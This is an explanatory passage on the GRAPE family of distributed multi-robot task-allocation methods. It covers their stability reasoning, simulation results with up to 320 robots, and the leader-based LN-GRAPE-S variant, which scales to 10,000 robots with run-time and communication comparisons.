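| Payoff the robots use | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 2.5 | 2 |

The first five places are now better than anything else, so robots fill them. A sixth robot joins only if it would get less than 2.5 elsewhere. The artificial payoff has to include size five because the fifth robot counts itself as a member of the team when it compares its options.

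If there are enough robots to meet all the minimums, every stable assignment meets them. If one task were short of robots, some robots would be idle or surplus to another task, and one of them would gain by moving. With too few robots, the method can fail badly. If eight robots face two tasks that each need five, they may split into two teams of four and complete neither.

The artificial payoffs cost nothing, unlike a bonus for human players, but they distort the robots' choices. In the example, a team of five has a true total of 15, but the robots act as if it were 55. This artificial total falls to 15 when a sixth robot joins, so the conditions for the 50% guarantee do not hold. Even when they hold, the guarantee weakens as the gap between the artificial and true totals grows.

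### Simulations with up to 320 robots

Jang and colleagues tested GRAPE only in simulations. Besides the peaked reward, they used one that rises with team size, but by less with each added robot. Most tests used 100 random scenarios per setting.

With 12 robots and three tasks, checking every possible assignment was practical, and GRAPE came close to the best one in almost all cases. With 80 to 320 robots, there were too many assignments to check, but the calculated lower bounds on GRAPE's performance averaged at least 60–70% of the maximum.

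In three scenarios with 320 robots and five tasks, the robots settled after 1,295 to 1,380 moves, far fewer than the theoretical bound of 51,360. The number of moves grew roughly with the square of the number of robots and fell when there were more tasks. Communicating only with neighbours slowed the robots down, because news of each move took time to spread.

Jang and colleagues also took a settled group of 160 robots and ten tasks, then added or removed robots or tasks. The more robots they added, the more new moves followed, but removing robots had no clear effect. This fits the theory, since a robot's departure never harms its former team. Removing tasks caused more moves than adding them, because whole teams had to switch to other tasks. In another test, up to 80% of the robots were inactive at each step. The group still settled after about the same number of moves, though it took longer.

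### Groups of 10,000 robots

Later versions of GRAPE handle much larger groups and robots with different capabilities, such as gripping or sensing. GRAPE-S lets each robot choose a task and which of its capabilities to use there. LeaderGRAPE-S divides the robots by capability and runs GRAPE-S separately in each group. *Extremely Large Collective Coalition Formation* (Pusalkar and Adams, 2026) introduces LN-GRAPE-S, in which robots with identical capabilities pick a leader at random. Only the leaders negotiate, and each can send many robots to a task at once.

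LN-GRAPE-S does not require preferences that are single-peaked at one. A leader's payoff is the amount its robots add to a task's value, so any move that benefits a leader raises the total value by as much as the leader gains. Therefore the moves must end, for the same reason as when all agents share a ranking of sizes.

The value of a task has the same peaked shape as in GRAPE, with the peak at the number of robots the task requires. Each robot's equal share of this value falls from the second robot on, but the total rises until the task has enough robots. If a leader's robots have one capability, its payoff therefore peaks when it sends exactly the number the task still lacks. Unlike the robots in GRAPE, the leaders have the same favourite size as the designer.

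Pusalkar and Adams compared the three methods on groups of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 simulated robots, with 25 random problems for each setting. The average run times for 10,000 robots with one capability each were as follows.

| Tasks | GRAPE-S | LeaderGRAPE-S | LN-GRAPE-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 h 37 min | 14 min | 9 s |
| 1,000 | 16 h 54 min | 1 h 29 min | 26 min |
| 5,000 | 39 h 23 min | 2 h 12 min | 4 h 19 min |

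GRAPE-S ran on a different computer from the other two, which may explain part of its slower times. Each method also ran on a single computer that simulated all the robots with instant communication, so the times for real robots could be quite different.

The savings in communication are even larger. With 10,000 robots, 5,000 tasks and two capabilities per robot, the leaders in LN-GRAPE-S exchanged 6.5 megabytes of messages on average, compared with 960 for LeaderGRAPE-S and 5,706 for GRAPE-S.

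LN-GRAPE-S found the best possible assignment in every setting but one. In the exception, with 1,000 robots, ten tasks and two capabilities per robot, it achieved 89.5% of the maximum on average and 63% in the worst case. Robots in LN-GRAPE-S bring both capabilities to a task even if the task needs only one, and with so few tasks there was often no better match.

LN-GRAPE-S is slower than LeaderGRAPE-S when there are half as many tasks as robots. The average team then has only two members, so leaders can no longer save time by sending large batches. Pusalkar and Adams explain that LeaderGRAPE-S does well here because its robots still prefer small teams, which helps them find good places quickly.
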